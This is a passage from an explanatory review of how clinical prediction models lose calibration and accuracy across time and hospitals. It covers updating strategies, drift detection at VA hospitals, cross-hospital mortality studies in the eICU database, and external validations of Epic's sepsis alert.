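| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Correcting the slope multiplied every coefficient by about 0.75. Refitting removed almost all the effect of sperm injection and reversed the sign of the coefficient for male infertility, which would have changed the ranking of some couples.

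The correction should depend on what has gone wrong. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, recommends correcting the intercept when the baseline risk has changed, correcting the slope as well when the spread of predictions is wrong, and re-estimating some or all predictor effects when the links between predictors and outcome have changed. Refitting can correct all three faults at once, but the number of recent cases limits how many coefficients can be estimated reliably.

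Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured this effect on US lung transplants. They built a model on transplants from 2007–2009 to predict death within a year. Then, quarter by quarter through 2010–2015, they updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The calibration slope is the b that would best correct the predictions. It is ideally 1, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

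| Strategy | Numbers estimated per update | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Correct intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Correct intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter left only four deaths per parameter and ruined the model's calibration. Refitting on eight quarters did as well as the simple corrections, but no better. Intercept corrections changed the AUROC slightly because it was calculated on 24 pooled quarters, and a different correction each quarter can reorder patients from different quarters, though not those within the same quarter. The model was already weak, so the comparison shows more about the danger of refitting on few cases than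 about how much a good refit could gain.

With more data, refitting can work better than recalibration. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes updating a model that classifies early pregnancies as failing, normal or ectopic (growing outside the womb). A formal test selected refitting over recalibration on both new datasets, but most of the improvement came from recalibration. On the later patients, the Brier score was 0.172 for the old model, 0.165 with a new intercept, 0.158 with a new slope as well, and 0.157 after refitting. Adding a new predictor, the hormone progesterone, lowered it to 0.150.

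Updating can also do harm when nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found worse calibration with updates than without, because each update adds some chance error. When the event rate did change, the model without updates still ranked patients as well as before, but its intercept moved steadily away from the right value. Using real data, *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, by Ma, Jia and Zhang, similarly found that correcting the intercept was more reliable than refitting when there were few recent outcomes, and that routine updates could add variability.

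### When to update, and by how much

A fixed timetable, such as refitting every January, takes none of this into account, so the VA researchers developed methods that use the data to decide when and how to update a model. *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) describes the three parts. The group published the test for choosing an update in 2019 and the drift detector in 2020.

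The first part is a *dynamic calibration curve*, which maps the model's predictions to the rates at which outcomes now occur. Each time a patient's outcome becomes known, the program moves the curve slightly towards it, so that it follows the model's recent performance. The distance between a patient's prediction and the curve is an estimate of the model's calibration error for that patient.

An existing drift-detection algorithm called adaptive windowing then monitors the series of errors. It keeps a window of recent patients and repeatedly checks whether the window can be split so that the average error is clearly higher after the split than before. When it finds such a split, it raises an alert and discards the older patients. The remaining patients all date from after the change, so they are the right ones for updating the model. The researchers set the detector to ignore decreases in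 error.

The final part is a statistical test that compares the options, from leaving the model unchanged to refitting it, and selects the simplest one that performs no worse than the more complex ones. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) used this test and found that logistic regression, L1-penalised regression, random forests and neural networks needed updates of different sizes at different times, so a single update schedule would not suit them all.

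In the 2025 study, Davis and colleagues applied the system to 1.7 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models until 2023. The test selected between keeping the model and correcting its intercept, its intercept and slope, or its whole calibration curve. The system recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Readmission also had the largest change in rate, from 9.3% to 7.3%. The system corrected all three models in 2014, the first year after training, so some of these updates may have repaired faults in the original models.

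Recalibration kept the death and pneumonia models' calibration stable but did not restore their accuracy at a fixed cut-off. For readmission it restored both, but the model then flagged a smaller share of the patients who were readmitted. That share had risen over the years with the original model, and recalibration brought it below its starting level. A fall would be expected with a cut-off fixed at 8.8%. As the original model's predictions became too high, more patients exceeded the cut-off, including more of those who would be readmitted. Correcting the predictions moved some of them back below it. A hospital that recalibrates a model should therefore review its alert threshold.

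A single correction for all patients can also miss groups that drift differently. About nine in ten operations were on men, so the curve mostly reflected men. In the pneumonia model, calibration got worse for men but stayed stable for women, and updating helped men more. A gap in the pneumonia model's accuracy between Black and white patients opened over the decade, and updating improved predictions for both groups without closing it.

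### English heart patients, whose ranking also slipped

The VA models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but other models may not. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used family doctor and linked hospital records of 1.1 million people in England to predict who would develop heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years. They rebuilt three well-known risk scores (QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN), trained a random forest on each score's predictors, and added BEHRT, a neural network that reads a patient's coded history in order.

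All the models were trained on patients whose prediction date was in 2000 or earlier, then tested on patients from each year up to 2010. The AUROC of every model fell as the gap in years grew, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. BEHRT and the random forests lost more AUROC than the traditional scores, though BEHRT still ranked patients best. Calibration also worsened, most for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence had changed substantially.

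To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the distribution of each predictor in the two periods using the *population stability index*. The index divides a predictor into bands and sums (q − p) ln(q/p) over them, where p and q are the shares of patients in a band before and after. Only blood pressure and smoking status had an index above 0.1, a common threshold for a notable change. Neither the patients nor the incidence of two of the diseases had changed much, so the researchers suspected that the relationships between predictors and disease had changed.

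This would explain the difference from the VA hospitals. If two patients have predicted risks of 20% and 15% and the odds halve for both, their risks become 11.1% and 8.1%, and the first still ranks higher. If a new treatment halves the odds only for the first, the risks become 11.1% and 15%, and the model ranks the two patients in the wrong order. Uneven changes like this lower the AUROC. Risks also changed somewhat unevenly for the VA kidney injury models, but apparently too little to disturb the ranking noticeably.

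AUROC can fall simply because patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models on new data, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and about a third of the fall came from more uniform patients. This is unlikely to be the main cause in England. When Li and colleagues retrained the models for each later year, the AUROC stayed within 2% across the years, so later patients were about as predictable as earlier ones. The study also excluded everyone who had neither developed the disease nor completed five years of follow-up, about two thirds of the eligible patients. If the reasons for leaving changed over time, this exclusion could explain some of the decline.

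Retraining barely improved calibration. Li and colleagues conclude that updating cannot correct a change in incidence, but the VA work and the formulas above suggest that an intercept correction can. The design of the retraining is a more likely explanation. Predicting heart failure five years ahead requires training patients with five years of follow-up, so a model for 2005 could learn only from patients up to 2000. It also learned from all the earlier patients, so its estimate of how common heart failure is was already years out of date when training finished. Kidney injury shows up within a hospital stay, so a VA hospital can correct its intercept with last month's patients.

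## Predicting death in intensive care across 179 US hospitals

The veterans' hospital and English models were applied to new patients in the health systems that had supplied their training data. Moving a model to another hospital in the same year raises a different problem, because the two hospitals may admit different patients and measure them differently from the start. The eICU database covers 208 hospitals over only two years, so researchers can study such moves with little effect from changes over time. Three teams have used it to predict death in hospital, and they disagree about how much performance a model loses when it moves.

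### One model per hospital

*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) started with 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals. Most were too small to train a model on, so the results for individual hospitals cover only the ten largest, each with at least 1,631 stays. The models were logistic regressions with 14 inputs from an older severity score, SAPS II: age, whether the patient came for planned surgery, and the worst value of each of 12 vital signs and laboratory results in the first 24 hours.

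The team drew 1,631 stays from one hospital, trained a model on 90% of them, tested it on the rest and then applied it to the other nine hospitals. They repeated this 100 times for every pair of hospitals. They also grouped all the hospitals into four US regions and tested models across regions in the same way, using 5,000 stays from each. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in parentheses.

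| | Between ten hospitals | Between four regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in the new place | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUROC from the training place | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope in the new place | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Change in slope from the training place | −0.074 (−0.279 to 0.121) | −0.008 (−0.081 to 0.075) |
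| Gap in missed deaths between racial groups | 9.3 points (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 points (1.8 to 7.4) |

The typical fall in AUROC between hospitals was small. SAPS II itself lost 0.02 when its developers first validated it. But the change varied widely, and some models did better at other hospitals than at their own. Models from hospital 73, the largest of the ten, lost far more than usual, with a median fall of 0.087 in AUROC and 0.312 in calibration slope.

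Slopes below 1 mean that predictions are too extreme, and they are common when a model has been trained on few cases. Death rates at most of the hospitals were between about 4% and 9%, so 1,468 training stays would contain roughly 60 to 140 deaths. Moving to another hospital lowered the slope by a median of 0.074, about half the distance between 0.853 and the ideal value of 1, so the models were probably somewhat overconfident at their own hospitals too. Regional models had far better slopes, but they also had three times as much training data, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of more hospitals from that of more patients.

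### Missed deaths by race

Singh and colleagues also compared two groups of patients: African American, Hispanic and Asian patients together, and everyone else. Race was not an input to the models. For each group they calculated the false negative rate, which is the share of deaths where the model had put the patient below the alarm threshold. They set the threshold at the new hospital's death rate.

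The median gap was 9.3 percentage points, and the same method missed more deaths in the minority group for some pairs of hospitals and more in the majority group for others. Neither AUROC nor the calibration slope showed where the gaps were large, so a hospital that checks only these two measures could overlook them.

Chance accounts for part of these gaps. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At a death rate of 6%, that is about four deaths, so one more missed death would raise the false negative rate by about 25 points. Resampling the same 74 patients 100 times does not remove this uncertainty, because it adds no new deaths. The regional estimates are uncertain too. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the estimated gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.7 to 17.4. The evidence for checking each group at each hospital is stronger than the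 evidence for any particular size of gap.

### Which characteristics differed

The difference in patient data was statistically significant for every pair of hospitals, but its size was only weakly correlated with the loss in AUROC or calibration. A hospital therefore could not have used this measure to predict whether a model would work there.

To find which variables were behind the differences, Singh and colleagues used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, which draws a graph linking variables that remain associated when others are held fixed. The hospital had direct links to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory results. The other measurements varied between hospitals only through these variables. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained some of the variation, but much remained unexplained.

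Race had direct links to nine inputs, including planned surgery and four of the vital signs, and four of the nine also varied directly with the hospital. Singh and colleagues infer that the relationship between race and the clinical measurements differs from hospital to hospital, which would explain why the racial gaps changed when models were moved between hospitals. The graph suggests hypotheses about this, but it contains only 14 inputs and a few facts about each hospital, and it cannot show whether a difference in blood pressure comes from the patients' health or from the care they received.

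### A pooled model against a local one

Hospital 73 looks quite different in an earlier study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) kept the 46 hospitals with at least 500 stays, which together had 50,106 stays. They trained one logistic regression with 82 inputs on half of the hospitals and tested it on each of the others.

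Cross-validation on the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854. At the unseen hospitals the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, with no consistent fall from the cross-validation figure. The variation in calibration was more serious. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.998 in cross-validation but ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 at the unseen hospitals. At the lower extreme the model predicted almost 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred, and at the upper extreme it predicted 70% as many as occurred.

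The team then tested whether a hospital would do better with its own model. At hospital 73, they set aside 500 patients for testing and added the others 200 at a time, using them both to recalibrate the pooled model and to train a local one. The pooled model's AUROC stayed at 0.849 because recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients. The local model's AUROC began at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients, by which point the model was well calibrated but still worse at ranking. Results were similar at two other hospitals.

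So models trained at hospital 73 performed poorly at other hospitals, while a model trained elsewhere worked well at hospital 73. The small training sample explains much of this. With about 1,500 patients, the number Singh and colleagues used, a model's performance is still improving steeply as patients are added. Hospital 73 also had a much lower death rate than the other nine hospitals, so its sample contained fewer deaths to learn from.

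### Searching for hospitals that are really different

Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, looked for hospitals where models trained elsewhere fail. They used a neural network that takes hourly data from the first 48 hours of each stay, and kept 29,082 patients from the 127 hospitals with at least 50 stays. They left out each hospital in turn, trained on the rest, and ranked the hospitals by how far the AUROC fell on the one left out. They used the 12 largest hospitals in the worst fifth for testing and the remaining 8 for tuning the models.

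They then compared three models on the same test patients:

- One trained on the other hospitals, with 17,962 patients, had an AUROC of 0.71.
- One trained only on other patients from the test hospitals, 1,525 of them, also had an AUROC of 0.71.
- One trained on patients from all the hospitals had an AUROC of 0.72.

The last two models are oracles, and neither did noticeably better than the model that had never seen the test hospitals. To remove the effect of sample size, Spathis and Hyland cut all three training sets to about 1,525 patients. The AUROCs were then 0.68, 0.67 and 0.69, or 0.73, 0.70 and 0.72 with a much smaller network.

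In the search, models had scored AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.88 on new patients from their own training hospitals. Local training did not repair the drop to 0.71 at those 12 hospitals, so their patients were probably harder to rank with these inputs, and the drop was probably not a failure of transfer. Chance also played a part in the selection. Nearly all the suspicious hospitals had between 100 and 400 patients, and some had an AUROC below 0.5, which suggests too few deaths for a stable estimate.

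Spathis and Hyland suggest that the processing that brought 208 hospitals into one database may have removed the differences they were looking for. They also suggest that the risk of death for given vital signs may not vary much between hospitals. Their result agrees with an earlier test of domain generalisation algorithms on the same database. However, the confidence intervals were about 0.15 wide, so the study could have missed a real gain of several hundredths. It also measured only AUROC, which does not reflect the calibration errors that Johnson and colleagues found.

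### Why three studies of one database disagree

| | Singh and colleagues | Johnson and colleagues | Spathis and Hyland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals compared | 10, with at least 1,631 stays | 46, with at least 500 stays | 127, with at least 50 stays |
| Source of the transferred model | One hospital | Half of the hospitals, pooled | Over 100 hospitals, pooled |
| What they compared it with | The same model on patients at home | A model trained at the new hospital | A model trained at the new hospitals |
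| Result for AUROC | Median fall of 0.018, but 0.087 for models from hospital 73 | 0.849 against 0.796 for the local model | 0.71 for both |

The comparison in the third row matters most. Singh and colleagues tested each model on patients from its own hospital and on patients from other hospitals, so the performance gap they measured includes any difference in how hard the two groups are to rank by risk. The other two studies held the patients fixed and changed the model, as an oracle comparison does. The source of the training data also matters, since a model trained at one hospital can learn that hospital's peculiarities, while a pooled model averages over many hospitals.

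Small samples exaggerate the variation between hospitals in all three studies. If a model's true AUROC is 0.85 at a hospital with 500 stays and 30 deaths, a standard formula shows that the measured AUROC will usually fall between about 0.76 and 0.94. *COMBIO* (2026), which tested a score built from routine blood tests, separated real differences from chance across 112 eICU hospitals. The median AUROC for death was 0.703, and the middle half of hospitals lay between 0.674 and 0.725. About 55% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce.

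Pooling the test patients can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give a set of possible outcomes (death, survival, both or neither) meant to contain the true one for 90% of patients. If the set is right for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of equal size, the pooled figure is 90%. For logistic regression, the paper's correction brought the worst group of patients 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when the hospitals were pooled, but only about 0.5 points closer when each hospital was measured separately. Errors may cancel out in the same way in the good regional figures of Singh and colleagues, so those figures offer limited reassurance to any one hospital.

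### Tests as a sign of worry

All three studies took the recorded values largely at face value, but the record also depends on what staff decided to measure. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was itself associated with survival over three years. For 118 of the 174 tests that allowed the comparison (68%), the timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did. Finlayson and colleagues appear to have taken their figure of 86% from this study, where it refers to the association between an order and survival. The figure for timing is 68%.

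Such signals depend on local habits. Suppose hospital A orders a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation, only for the one in five patients who worry the doctors. Of the tested patients, 20% die, compared with 2.5% of the rest, so 6% die overall. Hospital B has identical patients but tests everybody. A model that learned at hospital A to link a lactate order with a 20% risk of death will give that risk to every patient at hospital B, more than three times the true average.

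Jeanselme and colleagues call this *clinical presence shift*. Let X be the patient's full condition, O the list of measurements that staff take, E the time between them, and X* the part of X that reaches the record. The distribution of O and E changes, while P(X) and P(Y|X, E, O) stay the same. Since a model receives only X*, both P(X*) and P(Y|X*) change. This appears in the data as covariate shift and concept shift together, although the patients and their risks are the same.

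Jeanselme and colleagues propose DeepJoint as a remedy. It predicts survival, when the next measurement will be taken and which tests will be done from one internal summary of the laboratory results. A theorem suggests that predicting several related outcomes makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. However, it assumes infinitesimal changes, and the researchers acknowledge that medical settings are unlikely to differ so little.

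The weekend experiment on the Boston data supports this remedy less than the paper's conclusions suggest. Jeanselme and colleagues compared models trained on weekday patients with models trained on an equal number of weekend patients. They tested both on the same weekend patients and measured the difference in C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times. The difference was 0.011 for DeepJoint and for a simpler network that received the timing and missingness of tests as inputs. It was 0.016 for a network that ignored both and 0.015 for a model that used only each patient's last results. The standard deviations were around 0.01, larger than the differences between the methods. GRU-D, which also used observation patterns, had the largest difference, 0.020.

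### Separating physiology from observation patterns

Moving models between databases is a stronger test because routines differ more, and AUROC falls further. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that a Boston model kept an AUROC of about 0.90 on patients from 2017–2022 but scored 0.809 in eICU.

Pike's *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (October 2026) examined how much of the information in a record remains useful after such a move. The models predicted death in hospital for patients still in intensive care after 48 hours. Pike trained them on 7,762 Boston patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III and tested them on 21,682 later Boston patients and 43,878 eICU patients at 204 hospitals. The first set of inputs held mainly the latest recorded values. The second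 added trajectories (the severity, trend and variability of each measurement), and the third added observation patterns (how often and when staff took measurements).

Pike's main measure was the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A lower log loss is better.

| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, later Boston patients | Log loss, eICU |
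|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| With trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| With observation patterns too | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Trajectories improved predictions about equally at the hospital where the model was trained and in eICU. Observation patterns improved them at the training hospital but gave no clear benefit in eICU. When every eICU hospital was weighted equally, observation patterns made predictions slightly worse, increasing log loss by 0.0034 (95% confidence interval 0.0004 to 0.0064).

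Pike then reversed the direction and trained models on eICU patients. These models did benefit from observation patterns, both at eICU hospitals not used in training and in Boston, where log loss fell by 0.0054 on the MetaVision patients and by 0.0038 on the later ones. The benefit remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, so the larger sample does not explain it. Adding the later Boston patients to the Boston training set produced no clear benefit in eICU. A model trained on many hospitals' data may learn which signs of clinicians' worry are common to all of them, and here ordinary pooled training was enough to produce the benefit. But the databases also differ in their patients and variable definitions, so the diversity of the hospitals is only the most likely explanation.

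Models with observation patterns were also more fragile when measurements were missing. Pike deleted about three quarters of each eICU patient's measurements, keeping the same number either at random or spread across the 48 hours. Log loss was lower with the spread selection than with the random one, by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns but only 0.007 for the model with trajectories alone. Compared with deleting as many measurements at random, deleting the last 12 hours of data raised log loss by 0.032 for the model with observation patterns and 0.007 for the model with trajectories alone.

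Among models trained in eICU, those retrained on records with half or a quarter of the measurements regained the advantage of observation patterns, but their log loss on complete records rose by 0.004 and 0.018, respectively. Recalibration worked when half the measurements remained, gave inconclusive results when a quarter remained, and did not close the gap when the last 12 hours were missing.

A less demanding option was to keep both Boston models and use 10,909 eICU patients with known outcomes to weight them. The weight on the model with observation patterns was 0.498 with complete records, 0.257 with half the measurements and 0.091 with a quarter. Pike deleted measurements at random or by time, whereas a real hospital that tests less will mostly skip patients who seem well. These weights are therefore a guide to the direction of the adjustment, and each hospital would have to estimate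 its own.

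## The Epic sepsis alert outside the hospitals that built it

Unlike the mortality models that researchers tested across eICU hospitals on old records, the Epic Sepsis Model was already sending alerts to doctors and nurses at hundreds of US hospitals when its best-known outside test appeared in 2021. Epic Systems built version 1, a penalised logistic regression, on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The company released it in 2018. Because 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's record software, the model could reach many of them easily. Health systems commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

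### The test at Michigan

None of Epic's training data came from the University of Michigan's hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays there by 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). A stay counted as septic if it met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if the record had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

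The model's AUROC was 0.63. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. At a score of 6, Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Over the 319 days of the study, it flagged about 22 new patients a day, fewer than three of whom had or would develop sepsis.

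Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged, so the alert could have added little for them. The other 183 did not get antibiotics in time. The alert might therefore have sped up treatment for one in every 38 patients it flagged, including false alarms.

According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a hypothetical configuration. But the Michigan hospital's own operations committee had picked the threshold of 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6, and its AUROC would have stayed the same.

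Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a different reason for the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. A later study conflicts with this account, describing Epic's definition as relying on lactate values, but neither definition matches Michigan's.

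### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Timing matters because doctors often begin to treat sepsis before the record meets any formal definition of it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers kept the model and hospital the same and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

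| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order for a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so alerts at that stage identified patients with sepsis no better than picking patients at random would.

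Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model relied partly on doctors' decisions. Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who already suspects sepsis and prescribes them can raise the score. To test this, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. About 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 therefore probably comes from predicting earlier with less information. Dependence on doctors' orders could explain the remaining 0.06.

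The method may also have lowered the last figure slightly. The analysis used each patient's highest score. Septic patients treated soon after arrival had few scores, while patients without sepsis usually stayed for days and so had more chances of a high one. This would explain how a model could do slightly worse than guessing.

### Sicker hospitals, poorer patients and a pandemic

Michigan is a referral centre with many complicated cases, and the model seems to perform especially poorly at such hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study by Lyons and colleagues (2023) that compared the model's performance at nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more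 patients with cancer.

The likely reason is again that similar patients are harder to rank by risk. A patient with advanced cancer, for example, may have a fast pulse, a low blood count and failing kidneys without any infection. Lyons and colleagues concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. This is a problem for a sepsis alert because those hospitals have the fewest cases to catch. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three traits, which tend to occur together.

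Results were even worse at two emergency departments in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in 2023 to county hospitals whose patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and 7.6% of alerts were correct. Among septic patients who triggered an alert at some point, half did so only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

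Ostermayer and colleagues think that racial differences between these patients and Epic's original ones contributed to the result. Their evidence is thin, because sepsis was about equally common in each racial group in Houston and they did not report accuracy by group. They used a newer definition of sepsis than Epic did, which is at least as plausible a cause.

The first COVID-19 wave changed the patients at every hospital at once. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals and found that the share of patients with an alert kept rising after Michigan switched its alerts off. In the fifth week it reached 23%, or 1,504 alerts a day among 6,536 patients. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied at smaller ones.

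Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. This is compatible with the rise in alerts, because if a virus raises the scores of septic and non-septic patients alike, far more patients cross the fixed threshold of 6 but the model still ranks them about as well, as it did in the veterans' hospitals.

### A second version, trained locally

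Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Health systems can retrain the model on their own past patients. Its developers also changed the outcome it predicts to Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition, which requires suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

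Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned version 2 to their own records. Version 2 sent the alerts, while version 1 ran on the same patients without sending any. Version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. For each site, the table uses the alert threshold at which the model catches 60% of cases.

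| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The same score meant different things at different sites, even after local tuning. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUROC was again lowest at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites that consisted only of a referral centre.

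The last row covers patients for whom the model had no usable score. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, so they excluded patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the septic patients. The AUROC of 0.82 does not reflect that the model gave these patients no reliable warning.

Version 2 also had an easier task than version 1 had in 2021, because the newer studies include people who visited an emergency department and went home. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the higher figure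 comes from ranking septic patients above people well enough to go home, which a doctor can do without help.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. Counting only the scores before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Counting only those before the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly. At the four health systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues, however, counting only the scores before the first of any of these orders lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Unlike version 1, version 2 seems to identify sepsis before doctors act, though how well it does so depends on the hospital.

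The result depends even more on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by individual score. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning and found an AUROC of 0.86 by patient. When they took each hour of a stay separately and asked whether patients with high scores at that hour developed sepsis within the next eight, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The patient-level method compared the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score from the whole stay of a patient without sepsis, a comparison clinicians never face.

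Epic addresses the variation between hospitals with local tuning. In a TechTarget article by Vaidya, a company spokesperson responded to a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's tools by saying that most of its studies had tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has built-in ways to adapt to each site. That is a fair point about version 1, but the four tuned models still had AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, and the untuned model at Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals was in the middle of that range. None of these teams ran the tuned and untuned models on the same patients, which would be needed to show what tuning adds.

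### Separating the causes

Version 1 may have done worse at Michigan than Epic expected because the patients were different, because the researchers defined sepsis differently, because the model relied on orders that reflect care already under way, or because the original testing overstated its performance. Three of the studies changed one of these factors while holding most of the others fixed.

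| What changed | What stayed the same | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital (Wong, Currey and colleagues) | Version 1, the definition and the method of analysis | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| The definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) | Version 2 and the patients | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Which scores counted (Kamran and colleagues) | Version 1 and the hospital | 0.47 to 0.87 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of distribution shift. The same model ranked patients far better at one health system than at another when judged by the same rules. The comparison does not show whether this gap came from differences in the patients, care routines or the way staff fill in the record.

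The definition of sepsis had a smaller effect, though Dutta and colleagues measured it only for version 2. The model scored 0.94 on the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.85 on the CDC's surveillance definition. This order is surprising because the team had trained the model on Sepsis-3. Depending on the definition, sepsis was present in 1.2% to 2.9% of the same encounters, which changes the share of alerts that are correct at any threshold.

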